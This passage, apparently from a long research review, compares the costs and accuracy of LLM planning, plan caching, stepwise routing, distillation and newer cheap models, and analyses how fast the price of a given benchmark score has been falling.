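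Alkiek and colleagues estimate that writing 1,000 instructions with GPT-5.1 would cost $6.38, excluding hidden reasoning. At the example's higher prices, a library the size of MathQA's would cost about $480 and become cheaper than writing a new plan for each question after around 440,000 questions. If the planner reasons for 1,500 tokens in both cases, the library costs more than three times as much, but it breaks even after about 41,000 questions because each new plan also costs much more.

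Restructuring Arabzadeh and colleagues' traces into steps cost about $19. Generating the original reasoning, roughly 140 million tokens, would cost about $3,500 more at the example's prices. With the best rewritten traces, GPT-5's average cost per question fell from 1.22 to 1.04 cents, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose. The paper reports no per-question costs for the four smaller models.

In long agent tasks, the length of the stored text may have little effect on cost. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) found this on 40 *SkillsBench* tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

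### When no stored plan fits

Alkiek and colleagues' system always retrieves the five closest instructions, even if none is relevant. This is risky, since giving LLaDA a plan for a different problem lowered its GSM8K score by 4.6 points in St Sauver's tests.

One alternative is to leave the small model unaided when no stored guidance matches. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Guidance, Online Reasoning*, stored corrections from a large model as changes to the small model's internal values instead of as text. The software applies a correction only if the small model's current state is at least 0.95 similar to a stored state, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Qwen2.5-7B's average score on five tests rose from 47.5% to 55.4%, compared with 54.5% for the unaided 32-billion-parameter version. Replacing each matched correction with the average of all corrections lowered scores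 by 3.1 to 4.6 points across three model sizes, so matching accounted for a substantial part of the gain.

Another option is to pay for a new plan when no stored plan fits. In *Agentic Plan Caching* by Zhang, Wornow and colleagues (2025), a cheap model reduces each request to a keyword, such as "mean calculation". If the keyword matches a stored plan, Llama-3.1-8B adapts that plan to the new request. Otherwise, GPT-4o writes a new plan, and the system stores a general version of it if the final answer is correct. The table shows results on FinanceBench, a set of questions about financial documents.

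| Keyword match required | Requests using a stored plan | Total cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 46% | $1.86 | 85.5% |
| Over 80% similar | 54% | $1.15 | 83.0% |
| Over 60% similar | 64% | $0.93 | 77.0% |

When the system could store only one plan, it reused plans for 2% of requests, cost $3.97 and scored 92%. Compared with that, exact matching cut the cost by about half but lowered accuracy by 6.5 points. Looser matching saved more money but caused more mistakes. Because the library starts empty, the system found a stored plan for only 14% of the first fifth of requests, so a service with few customers would see smaller savings than these.

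Reusing plans can save money even when requests have little in common. On GAIA, a varied set of research and tool-use tasks, few opening requests matched a stored plan, but the agent could reuse parts of old plans when it revised its approach midway. The total cost fell from $69.02 to $16.27, while accuracy fell only from 37.6% to 37.0%. Using the small planner for everything would have cost $3.16, but accuracy would have dropped to 19.4%.

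## Is a plan the cheapest way to get a better answer?

Money spent on a plan could instead pay for more reasoning by the small model, training for it, a few steps written by the large model, or a different model. Few experiments test plans against these alternatives at equal cost, so this comparison has to combine results from different studies. A plan is rarely the cheapest improvement for short questions, but the case for one is stronger in long tasks.

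### More work from the small model

The simplest alternative to a plan is to let the small model reason for longer. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with its thinking mode on and off. Turning it on raised accuracy from 53.0% to 77.1% and lengthened the average response from 1,943 tokens to 8,728. At Haiku 5.5's price of $0.50 per million output tokens, the extra tokens would cost 0.34 cents. The same amount would buy about 85 output tokens from Fable 5.2, not counting the charge for reading the question. The plans tested in mathematics typically added 5 to 12 points, so a plan that short is unlikely to match the 24 points gained from thinking.

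The small model can also organise its own work. Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues (2026), in *GVS5H*, tested a scaffold in which one model is both manager and worker:

1. As manager, the model writes a strategy of three to six sentences and a first list of tasks.
2. As worker, in a fresh session, it notes the main difficulty, possible approaches and likely pitfalls in a shared file.
3. The manager picks one task. A new worker carries it out and saves its code and notes.
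4. Software runs the code on the problem's public examples, where it can, and tells the manager about any failure. The cycle repeats up to ten times.

Each system ran five times on 100 recent hard programming problems from a test called LiveCodeBench. The costs are for one run through all 100 problems.

| Model | One call | Cost | With manager | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.4% | $0.41 | 81.2% | $1.50 |
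| GPT-5.6 Terra | 80.8% | $3.41 | 88.0% | $11.71 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 84.2% | $2.73 | 93.0% | $5.76 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.4% | $3.46 | 92.0% | $15.43 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 66.8% | $18.95 | 92.4% | $47.82 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.4% | $61.11 | – | – |

The scaffold roughly triples the cost, but Luna with a manager still matched the score of a single call to Terra for 44% of the price. Terra's tokens cost ten times as much as Luna's. Gao and colleagues corrected two faults in the benchmark's grader, which raised both scores by about 11 points, but the scores were also level under the original grading.

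Switching models was sometimes better than adding the scaffold. One call to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was as accurate as Terra with a manager and cost 70% less. Some of the savings also depend on current prices. Qwen3.8-27B with a manager cost less than Fable 5, but a 28% rise in Qwen's price would make their costs equal.

Part of the gain may come from the public examples, which the software could run for 73 of the problems. Running them gave the manager feedback that a single call never gets. An earlier version of the scaffold without this check raised Claude Opus 5 from 88% to 95% and Qwen3.6-35B from 26% to 44%, but left Kimi K3 at 86%, in one run per model. Gao and colleagues did not compare the scaffold with other uses of the same number of tokens. For $1.50, Luna could have made three separate attempts at every problem, and software could have kept one that passed the public examples.

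Extra calls to a model don't always help. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) found that none of its methods for using more calls on command-line tasks did better than a single call for the first three cheap models tested.

### Does the planner have to be a larger model?

Luna's results suggest that a small model can sometimes write a useful plan but doesn't do so unprompted. On one problem about paths through a tree-shaped network, Luna's single call produced 4,092 characters of faulty code that attempted to track every unfinished path. With the scaffold, Luna first noted that at most two unfinished paths can meet at any point, which simplified the problem, and a worker then solved it in 2,166 characters. However, the scaffold succeeded and the single call failed in only two of the five runs.

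The scaffold added about 1.1 cents to Luna's cost per problem. For the same money, Terra could act as an outside planner, reading the problem and writing about 800 tokens, including hidden reasoning. That is less than a third of its usual output on these problems. To beat the scaffold, Terra's plan would have to raise Luna's score by more than 11 points. Gao and colleagues did not test whether it would.

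Separating planning from execution is less useful for models that already plan well. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared a single agent with a separate planner and executor that used the same model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the planner and executor succeeded slightly more often, on 74.8% of tasks, but cost $0.80 per task, compared with $0.56 for the single agent. With the stronger Opus 4.6, separating the two roles lowered the success rate on one of the platforms. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), planning mainly reduced the cost for stronger models, while it made a weaker model, Nemotron-3 30B, more successful but required more computation.

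### Training the ability in

Reasoning distillation trains a small model on a large model's full reasoning. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of each of five Qwen2.5 models, one on ordinary answers from Qwen3-235B and the other on answers from the same model with its reasoning included. The table gives each version's average score on open-ended mathematics (GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME).

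| Parameters | Trained on ordinary answers | Trained on reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 17.7 | 22.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 24.1 | 43.7 |
| 3 billion | 39.9 | 55.4 |
| 7 billion | 45.0 | 66.3 |
| 14 billion | 53.6 | 74.7 |

The 3-billion-parameter reasoning model beat the ordinary 14-billion-parameter one but needed far more tokens. If its answers were seven times as long, which is typical for these tasks, it used about 50% more computation per answer, because multiplying parameters (in billions) by relative answer length gives 21 for the smaller model and 14 for the larger one.

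Boizard and colleagues found that, at equal training compute, larger ordinary models did better than smaller reasoning models at every scale they tested. On open-ended mathematics, for example, the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model performed about as well as the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model but took 1.6 times as much computation to train. At equal compute per answer, the reasoning models were competitive only on open-ended tasks, and mainly from 7 billion parameters up. The smallest models wasted many tokens on wrong answers, which were 1.5 to 2 times as long as right ones.

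Distillation added 15 to 21 points for models with at least 1.5 billion parameters, more than most plans did, but whether it is cheaper than a plan depends on the small model's price. In the earlier example, where the small model costs $5 per million tokens written, a plan costs 0.41 cents, as much as 820 extra tokens from the small model. If distillation lengthens a 1,000-token answer to 7,000 tokens, the answer costs 3.5 cents, more than the 2.65 cents for a direct answer from the large model. At Haiku 5.5's price, 7,000 tokens cost 0.35 cents, less than a tenth of the price of a 1,000-token answer from Fable 5.2.

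Training on reasoning can also damage other abilities. With only mathematical training material, the 3-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 48.6 on general open-ended tasks, including IFEval, while the version trained on ordinary answers to the same material scored 59.8. A compromise that uses less compute is to include reasoning in only a quarter to a half of the training examples, which produced most of the gain.

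### Handing over single steps

Using a plan means paying for help before the small model starts. *Confidence-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), by a different group from the one that built COPE, describes a system called STEER that instead gets help when the small model's confidence is low. After each step of a solution, STEER averages the highest raw scores behind the model's choice of tokens to get a confidence score, s. In mathematics, it counts only the tokens in mathematical expressions.

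The scores from many problems tend to form two clusters, one confident and one unconfident. STEER fits a bell curve to each cluster and calculates the probability that a step belongs to the confident one:

P(confident | s) = π_c·f_c(s) / [π_c·f_c(s) + π_u·f_u(s)]

Here f_c(s) and f_u(s) are the heights of the two curves at s, and π_c and π_u are the shares of steps in each cluster. If the probability is below a set threshold, the large model writes the next step. The small model takes over again once confidence recovers.

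Si and colleagues replaced the fixed threshold rule with a small neural network that learns when to hand over based on the step's position and length as well as its confidence. The table shows results for both systems. "Broader tasks" are planning, logic and questions that combine several facts.

| System | Models | Test | Large model alone | Combined | Computation saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
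| STEER | Qwen 1.5B and 7B | MATH-500 | 79.6% | 79.6% | 30% |
| STEER | Gemma 4B and 12B | MATH-500 | 84.4% | 85.8% | 23% |
| STEER | Gemma 4B and 12B | Broader tasks | 63.4% | 58.0% | 31% |
| Si and colleagues | Qwen 1.5B and 7B | GSM8K | 94.6% | 94.5% | 54% |
| Si and colleagues | Qwen 1.5B and 7B | MATH-500 | 79.6% | 82.8% | 41% |

On these mathematics tests, handing over single steps matched the large model, which plans alone did not do for any pairing tested on MATH-500. However, the models paired in the single-step tests were closer in size and ability, so there was less of a gap to close. STEER's best-known result is 20% higher accuracy on AIME with 48% less computation. The 20% is a relative gain, from 8.3% to 10.0%, or about two more problems out of 120.

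Outside mathematics, STEER did only slightly better than choosing a model at random. It scored 58% on the broader tasks, while randomly sending each whole question to one of the two Gemma models would score about 56% with the same total computation.

The method also works less well with commercial models, which provide little access to their token scores. Si and colleagues paired Qwen with GPT-4.1-mini and cut the API cost by 62% on MATH-500 at equal accuracy, not counting the cost of running Qwen. On the harder OmniMath, they saved only 15% and accuracy fell by 4.4 points. Frequent handovers can be expensive because the large model has to process the solution so far each time. SpecReason, which uses the large model to grade every step, cost 2.8 times as much on MATH-500 as GPT-4.1-mini alone.

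With the Gemma models, STEER called on the large model at a fairly steady rate throughout correct solutions, so the difficulty wasn't confined to the start. A plan written in advance can't respond to difficulties that arise partway through.

### Choosing a newer cheap model

A buyer can also replace the small model. *AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested 16 open models and GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model from 2025, on 30 tasks that mostly involve using software tools. The best open model was Google's gemma4:26b, which has 26 billion parameters.

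| Kind of task | gemma4:26b | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions without tools | 100% | 80.0% |
| Using one tool | 100% | 97.8% |
| Using two tools in sequence | 73.3% | 82.2% |
| Choosing a path from an earlier result | 53.3% | 51.1% |
| Combining conflicting sources | 40.0% | 42.2% |
| Long tasks with lasting constraints | 0% | 10.2% |
| Overall | 60.0% | 59.6% |

Each passed task cost 3.3 cents with GPT-5, 1.1 cents with Gemma on a rented chip and 0.22 cents with Gemma on a Mac. Gemma, working without a plan, was 3 to 15 times cheaper. Part of this advantage comes from Gemma being newer, since the price of a given level of performance falls over time.

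The overall tie depends on the mix of tasks. All nine of GPT-5's failures at following instructions came from one task, in which a keyword check rejected its paraphrases. Accepting those paraphrases would have raised its overall score by about 3 points. GPT-5 was clearly better on the long tasks, where planning help might seem most useful, but it still failed about 90% of them.

A prompt that told models to plan first, then execute and submit, lowered the scores of all four models that received it, by 5 points for Gemma and 33 for Ministral-3 8B. Ministral obeyed an instruction not to use tools during planning, then answered without ever using them.

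A low price doesn't always save money. With reasoning turned on and running on a rented chip, Qwen3-32B cost 6.2 cents per passed task, nearly twice as much as GPT-5, and passed only 48% of the time.

### When the more expensive model costs less

Goedecke, a software engineer, argues from cases like this that people should nearly always buy the strongest model they can afford. In *Just pick the smarter model* (November 2026), Goedecke points out that a model with five times the price per token costs half as much if it needs a tenth of the tokens. If output tokens make up most of the bill, the large model is cheaper per correct answer when

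L_out / S_out < (T_small / T_large) × (A_large / A_small)

T is the average number of tokens a model writes, and A is its accuracy. The table applies this to Goedecke's hypothetical example and to measured pairs.

| Small and large model | Price ratio | Token ratio | Accuracy ratio | Cheaper per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedecke's example | 5 | 10 | 1 | Large |
| Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-5.6 Terra | 4.7 | 27 | 1.2 | Large |
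| GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra | 10 | 1.2 | 1.1 | Small |
| GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Fable 5 | 4.2 | 0.2 | 1.1 | Small |

The measured pairs come from Gao and colleagues' single calls. Qwen3.8-27B wrote so many tokens that each correct answer cost 28 cents, compared with 4.2 cents for Terra. Fable 5 wrote over four times as many tokens as Terra at a higher price, and cost 68 cents per correct answer.

*OckBench* (2025) gives another example that favours the larger model. Qwen3.5-9B solved 21.5% of the benchmark's problems with an average of 116,200 tokens, while the 397-billion-parameter version solved 67.5% with 26,200. By the formula, the larger model costs less per correct answer unless its tokens are about 14 times as expensive. Chen and colleagues, who compared total cost without adjusting for accuracy, similarly found that Claude Opus 4.6 cost 35% less than Gemini 3.1 Pro over nine tasks,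 despite having twice the list price.

Goedecke also argues that people often misjudge what problem they have. When some users can't sign up, the underlying problem may be an overloaded database or code that works only by accident. A strong model may notice this if it does the work itself, but if it only writes the plan, it relies on the executor to recognise and report that something is wrong. Goedecke makes an exception for batch processing and large mechanical rewrites, where a strong model's plan is also most likely to be enough.

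### When a plan is the better purchase

If both models would write answers of the same length, and reading costs little, then

cost of pair / cost of large model alone ≈ (plan tokens / answer tokens) + (S_out / L_out)

Suppose a plan takes 1,600 tokens, including hidden reasoning, and the large model's tokens cost 80 times as much as the small model's. For a 1,000-token answer, using both models costs 61% more than using the large model alone. For a 20,000-token answer, using both costs 91% less, or 67% less if the large model's tokens cost only four times as much. A plan therefore needs to be short compared with the work it guides, and the small model's tokens need to be much cheaper than the large model's.

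Long agent tasks often meet the first requirement. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested many pairings of planner and executor on five sets of tasks and found that the executor typically cost six times as much as the planner. Cutting such an executor's cost by 90% would reduce the total by 77%, while a free planner would save only 14%. On a set of olympiad problems, Claude Opus 4.6 planning for Qwen3.5-27B scored 80.6% at one-twelfth the cost of using Opus in both roles. That comparison may overstate the saving, because a single agent is often cheaper than two using the same model.

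The executor also has to be capable enough to use the plan. On FinanceBench, Qwen3.5-4B scored 28.7% with its own plans but 20.0% with plans from the 27-billion-parameter version. When the small model planned and the larger one carried out the plan, the score was 60.0%. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) found that cheap Luna workers were useful for gathering information that a stronger GPT model, Sol, then acted on. When Luna wrote the code, the team did worse than Sol alone and cost more.

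Even with a capable executor, a better plan helps only if the choice of approach limits the score. Jiang and colleagues tested this by upgrading the planner and the executor separately from Qwen3.5-4B to the 27-billion-parameter version. They averaged each upgrade's effect over two cases, one with the smaller model in the other role and one with the larger. On MedAgentBench, where the agent has to pick the right request to a hospital records system, the better planner added 29 points and the better executor added 3. On FinanceBench, the better planner lowered the score by 5.7 points and the better executor raised it by 34.3.

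They also compared mixed pairs with splitting the tasks between the two models at the same total cost, so that each model handled its share from start to finish. On a set of real software bugs, GPT-5.4 planning for the cheaper MiniMax-M2.7 scored 44 points higher than splitting the tasks. With the roles swapped, the pair scored 8 points lower. On FinanceBench, mixed pairs of commercial models did about as well as splitting the tasks, because the models were so similar in accuracy that it mattered little which one planned.

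## How fast is the price of a given level of performance falling?

The cheap newer models in the last comparison are part of a wider trend, in which the cost per question of reaching a fixed benchmark score has been falling by a factor of roughly 5 to 13 a year. Estimates for particular tests and scores range from a factor of under 2 to about 900 a year. At 5 to 13 a year, the cost would fall by 45%, the share of API charges that COPE saved with GPT-4o, in about three to four and a half months.

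### Fitting a line to falling prices

The usual method has three steps:

1. Choose a benchmark and a score, such as GPT-4o's 79% on MATH-500.
2. List the models that reach the score in order of release, keeping each one that was cheaper than all the earlier ones.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the price:

ln(price) = a − b·t

yearly factor = e^b

Here t is time in years, and a and b are the line's starting point and slope. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, applied this method to six benchmarks in 2025. Its data for the MATH-500 example cover four models.

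| Model | Released | Price per million tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $7.50 | 79% |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | $0.26 | 79% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | September 2024 | $0.13 | 83% |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | $0.12 | 81% |

The slope of the line through these points is about 6.6, which implies that the price falls by a factor of about 700 a year. But the data cover only seven months, during which the price fell about 60-fold. Nearly all of that fall came in the first two months, when GPT-4o-mini cut the price by a factor of 29. Over the next five months, the price fell by just over half. The annual rate is therefore extrapolated mostly from one large drop.

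Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. The slowest fall was for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo in programming. The fastest was for matching GPT-4o's 53% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, but that estimate is based on four models released within seven months. The price of matching GPT-4's lower score on the same test fell by a factor of 40 a year. Epoch warned that the fastest drops were recent and might not last.

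### Price per token and price per question

Epoch's 2025 figures are prices per token, but what a user pays for an answer also depends on its length. If tokens become 20 times cheaper while answers become four times longer, the cost per question falls only fivefold. This difference has become important because reasoning models write so many hidden tokens.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore calculated what it cost to run each model on a whole benchmark, using the lowest token prices available at the time. Their data run from April 2024 to November 2025. Instead of fitting a separate line for each score, they fitted one equation to models with different scores:

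ln(cost of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁·ln(s / (1 − s)) + β₂·t

The score s is a fraction between 0 and 1, and the fit determines the β terms. β₂ gives the change in cost over time for models with equal scores, so the yearly factor is e^(−β₂). The main analysis leaves out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one.

The cost fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7 on a mock AIME contest (5.3 to 25.9). On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the estimate was 4.7, but with only 13 data points the interval ran from 0.7 to 32. A factor below 1 means the cost rose, so it is unclear whether the cost fell on this benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues summarise their results as a fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

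Epoch AI's newer estimate is also based on cost per question. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill and found that costs had fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, the cost after a year is 8% of what it was, a 13-fold fall. According to a summary by Roodman and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, the annual fall was 16- to 19-fold in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games.

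The main example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond. In January 2025, the cheapest way to reach it was an OpenAI reasoning model that cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents per question, a 725-fold drop. The price fell by a factor of more than 80 a year, well above the average.

Erol and colleagues found that cost-of-pass, the expected cost of a correct answer, fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on MATH-500 and 3.23 a year on AIME 2024. Much of this gap is probably due to the human expert in their method, whose fee doesn't fall when models improve. Cheap models could already solve most of MATH-500 by early 2025, but many AIME problems still went to the expert.

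### Prices across the whole market

All these studies follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, followed the average model on sale instead, using 21,024 list prices and a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores. The basic equation is

ln(price per token) = α + β × capability + month effect

The month effects show that from January 2025 to July 2026, prices for models of equal capability fell by 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), which is a factor of 1.67. Half of the fall came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. These prices did not fall between January and July 2026.

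The prices of existing models fell by only about 7% a year, so nearly all of the improvement came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) found the same pattern on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch easily between models. The price at equal quality fell there by about 70% a year, a factor of 3.3, but developers of closed models changed a model's price in only 4.8% of months, so a customer who keeps using the same model gets almost none of the saving.

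| Study | What it measures | Period | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2025) | Price per token, cheapest model | 2021 to early 2025 | 9 to 900 |
| Erol and colleagues | Cost per correct answer | To early 2025 | 3.2 and 24.5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost per question, best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 |
| Roodman | Cost per question, cheapest model | 2023 to 2026 | 13 |
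| Zhang, Zhang and Xu | Price per token, whole marketplace | 2024 to 2026 | 3.3 |
| Zhu | Price per token, average model | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.67 |

### Why the estimates differ

The measured rate of decline depends most on the choice of score. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their GPQA Diamond scores, the cost fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest group and 1.7 in the lowest. The rate also depends on how recently a performance level was first reached. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached level falls by a factor of 75 a year at first, but by only 4.7 a year two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, which competitors then remove. A study's average therefore depends heavily on how many newly reached levels it includes.

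This may partly explain why Zhu's figure is so low. When Zhu looked only at the cheapest models, the lowest price per token fell by a factor of 1.6 a year for above-median capability (as of January 2025) and 2.3 for the top quarter. Cheap models could already reach the median, so the price of that capability included little premium that could still fall. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but had data on only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch's estimate, too few to test the factor of 13.

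Epoch's 2025 figures also differ from the 5 to 10 in *The Price of Progress* because Gundlach and colleagues counted the extra tokens newer models use, left out the market's early years and had almost ten times as many models per benchmark. Their estimates don't clearly conflict with Roodman and Bye's, whose 16 to 19 for mathematics is higher than Gundlach and colleagues' 11.7 for the mock AIME but well inside its confidence interval.

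For programming, the LessWrong post *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* reports a much faster decline, about 64-fold a year. On WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks, GPT-4's 2023 score cost about 60 cents, and Llama-3.3-70B later matched it for 0.14 cents. The wide interval for SWE-bench Verified includes halving every three months but not every two, so it's unclear how far the two-month rate applies to ordinary software work.

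### Algorithms, hardware and competition

A price can fall because a model needs less computation, because chips get cheaper or because sellers accept smaller profits. Gundlach and colleagues separated these causes using open-weight models, which any company can download and host. Competition should keep the price of hosting them close to the cost of the hardware, so a fall in their prices mostly reflects technical progress. Dividing this fall by the fall in hardware prices leaves the part due to algorithms. Comparing open models with the market as a whole gives a rough estimate of the effect of competition. Their figures multiply as follows:

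| Test | Algorithms | Hardware | Competition and other causes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 3.2 | 1.43 | 1.15 | 5.3 |
| Mock AIME | 3.3 | 1.43 | 2.5 | 11.7 |

"Algorithms" here covers everything that reduces the computation needed for a task, including better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs. On GPQA Diamond, algorithms account for about 70% of the fall in price on a logarithmic scale. On the mock AIME, they account for about half. The total price falls faster on the mock AIME than on GPQA Diamond, and the difference comes almost entirely from the competition column.

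The hardware factor may be slightly too high. The calculation treats hardware costs as falling by 30% a year, which gives 1.43, but according to the title of the cited hardware study, performance per dollar improves by 30%, which gives 1.3. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also gives a factor of about 1.3. Using 1.3 raises the algorithmic factor to about 3.5, a small change compared with its 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA Diamond.

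The choice of models is a bigger source of uncertainty. Among all open-weight models, including those that were poor value when they came out, the cost of reaching a given GPQA Diamond score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, which is less than the improvement in hardware alone. The factor of about 3 therefore describes progress among the best-value open models rather than a typical release.

### Tuning to benchmarks

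Developers can also raise a cheap model's score by training it on benchmark questions, deliberately or by accident. The price of a given score then falls faster than the price of the ability the score is supposed to measure.

Zhu tested nine of the benchmarks that link older and newer models on the capability scale. Six behaved differently for models from different years in a way that fits such contamination, though other differences between the models could also explain it. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models but slowed the estimated fall in prices. In one version of the index, the estimate went from 59% a year to 32%. In Zhu's main version, it went from 40% to 29%, a change that could be due to chance. A benchmark can therefore rank models correctly while overstating how quickly a given level of performance is getting cheaper.

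### The rising cost of the best model

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, over the same period, the cost of running the top-scoring model on their three benchmarks grew by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. The best model can become more expensive to run even as the price of a given level of performance falls. If computation becomes 10 times cheaper but the next improvement needs 100 times as much of it, the best model costs 10 times more to run. In an extreme case from December 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

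Some of the apparent progress therefore came from spending more. Among the best-value models on GPQA Diamond, a year's improvement was enough to raise a score of 50% to about 79%, but only to about 66% with cost held fixed. Spending made less difference on the mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified, perhaps because reinforcement learning improved the skills they test without directly making answers more expensive.

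The range of 3 to 18 is based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, and the data end in November 2025. More recent results from an electronics test suggest that the cost of the best model can also fall.

### Razavi-Bench: a cheap score and a costly answer

*Razavi-Bench* (Zhang, Toomey and Jang, 2026) tested 73 models on 50 questions about analog circuits. The models were released between May 2024 and November 2026, and each answered every question three times at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-6 Luna graded the answers. The top score rose from 29% to 98%. Nearly 90% of that improvement came before the full reference answers were public, so memorisation can't explain most of it.

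The table shows the lowest cost of all 150 answers at each score. The last column converts the fall into a yearly factor.

| Score | When first reached | In November 2026 | Fall | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $2.41 (Gemini 3 Flash, December 2025) | $0.22 (Qwen 3.7 Flash) | 11-fold | 14 |
| 70% | $2.41 (Gemini 3 Flash, December 2025) | $0.93 (GPT-6 Luna) | 2.6-fold | 2.8 |
| 80% | $19.27 (GPT-5.3, February 2026) | $2.73 (Gemini 3.7 Flash) | 7.1-fold | 14 |
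| 90% | $79.33 (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) | $4.77 (Hy4) | 17-fold | 850 |

A single benchmark thus yields nearly the whole range of published estimates. The 60% and 70% rows start from the same model at the same price, so the difference between factors of 14 and 2.8 comes entirely from the score threshold the researchers chose. The factor of 850 is another price drop over a short period, extrapolated to a full year.

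The cost of the best performance rose and then fell. The first model to pass 80% cost eight times as much as the first to pass 70%, and the first to pass 90% cost four times as much as the first to pass 80%. But by November the top model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 98% for about $28, roughly a third of what Fable 5 cost in June.

Zhang, Toomey and Jang compared the cost of correct answers before 2026 and since July 2026, using questions that models had answered with full credit in both periods. The median cost of a full-credit answer fell only slightly, from 5.2 cents to 3.9 cents, because cheaper models could now answer correctly. For any one question, the cost rose because answers lengthened faster than token prices fell.

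These results differ because the table follows the cheapest model that reaches a score, while the median includes every model that answered correctly, however expensive. The highest reasoning setting also makes answers longer than many users need. Customers get the large savings by looking for the cheapest adequate model. Those who always buy a newer model of the usual kind may pay as much as before for answers that the older model already got right.

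### A cascade's saving in months

A one-off saving can be compared with these trends by calculating how long prices would take to fall by the same amount:

months = 12 × ln(old cost / new cost) / ln(yearly factor)

In its largest saving on MATH-500, COPE cut the API cost per million problems from $5,025 to $2,766, a factor of 1.8. If prices fall by a factor of 13 a year, they fall that much in 12 × 0.597 / 2.565, or 2.8, months. The table applies the same formula to other savings described earlier that left accuracy about the same.

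| Saving | Factor | At 13 a year | At 5 a year | At 1.67 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPE with GPT-4o | 1.8 | 2.8 months | 4.5 months | 14 months |
| COPE with GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.4 months | 3.8 months | 12 months |
| Reused plans on GAIA | 4.2 | 6.8 months | 10.8 months | 34 months |

The slower rates probably apply better to COPE. GPT-4 Turbo had scored 74% on MATH-500 in November 2023, so that level of performance was no longer new by 2025. If prices fall 4.7-fold a year, the rate Roodman and Bye give for two-year-old performance levels, COPE's saving with GPT-4o equals 4.6 months of price decline.

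### When the savings multiply and when they vanish

A customer can save money from both a cascade and falling prices. The cost of a cascade is the number of tokens each model uses multiplied by that model's price, added across the models. If both prices fall fivefold and the number of tokens stays the same, the bill also falls fivefold. The large model alone would then cost $1,005 instead of $5,025, and COPE would cost $553 instead of $2,766. Switching from the large model to COPE and paying the lower prices would therefore cut the original $5,025 bill by a factor of 9. After that, the bill would fall only as prices do, because switching to the cascade saves 45% once.

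The savings multiply fully only if both models' prices fall at the same rate. Suppose the large model writes a plan a tenth as long as the answer, and the small model writes the answer with tokens that cost a quarter as much. Excluding the cost of input tokens, the pair costs about 35% as much as the large model alone. If the large model's price then halves while the small model's stays the same, the pair costs 60% as much, and the saving shrinks from 65% to 40%.

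Better small models, such as Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, can make a larger model's help unnecessary. The saving from that help can also vanish if the large model in the comparison is out of date. For example, switching from GPT-4o to GPT-4o-mini saved far more than using COPE with GPT-4o, and lost little accuracy. In Epoch AI's data, by December 2024 Phi 4 scored slightly higher than GPT-4o on MATH-500 at about a sixtieth of GPT-4o's original price per token. A customer who had switched to Phi 4 would have paid more by going back to a cascade built around GPT-4o, even though the cascade's published saving was real.

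A fair comparison therefore uses the cheapest single model that reaches the required accuracy on the day of purchase. When only the newest model reaches it, no cheaper model can replace it, so a plan or cascade is most useful. But this is also when prices fall fastest. At the initial rate of a 75-fold drop per year, a 45% saving equals less than two months of price decline.

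## What do cheaper matches to leading models mean for access to AI?

At first, only the newest AI models have a new ability, but it later spreads to many more users and developers, a process called capability diffusion. Sometimes a small model matches last year's leading models by itself, and anyone with a copy can keep using it. In other cases, a small model performs well only with plans from a leading model, so its users depend on the company that owns the leading model.

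### Leading performance on a gaming computer

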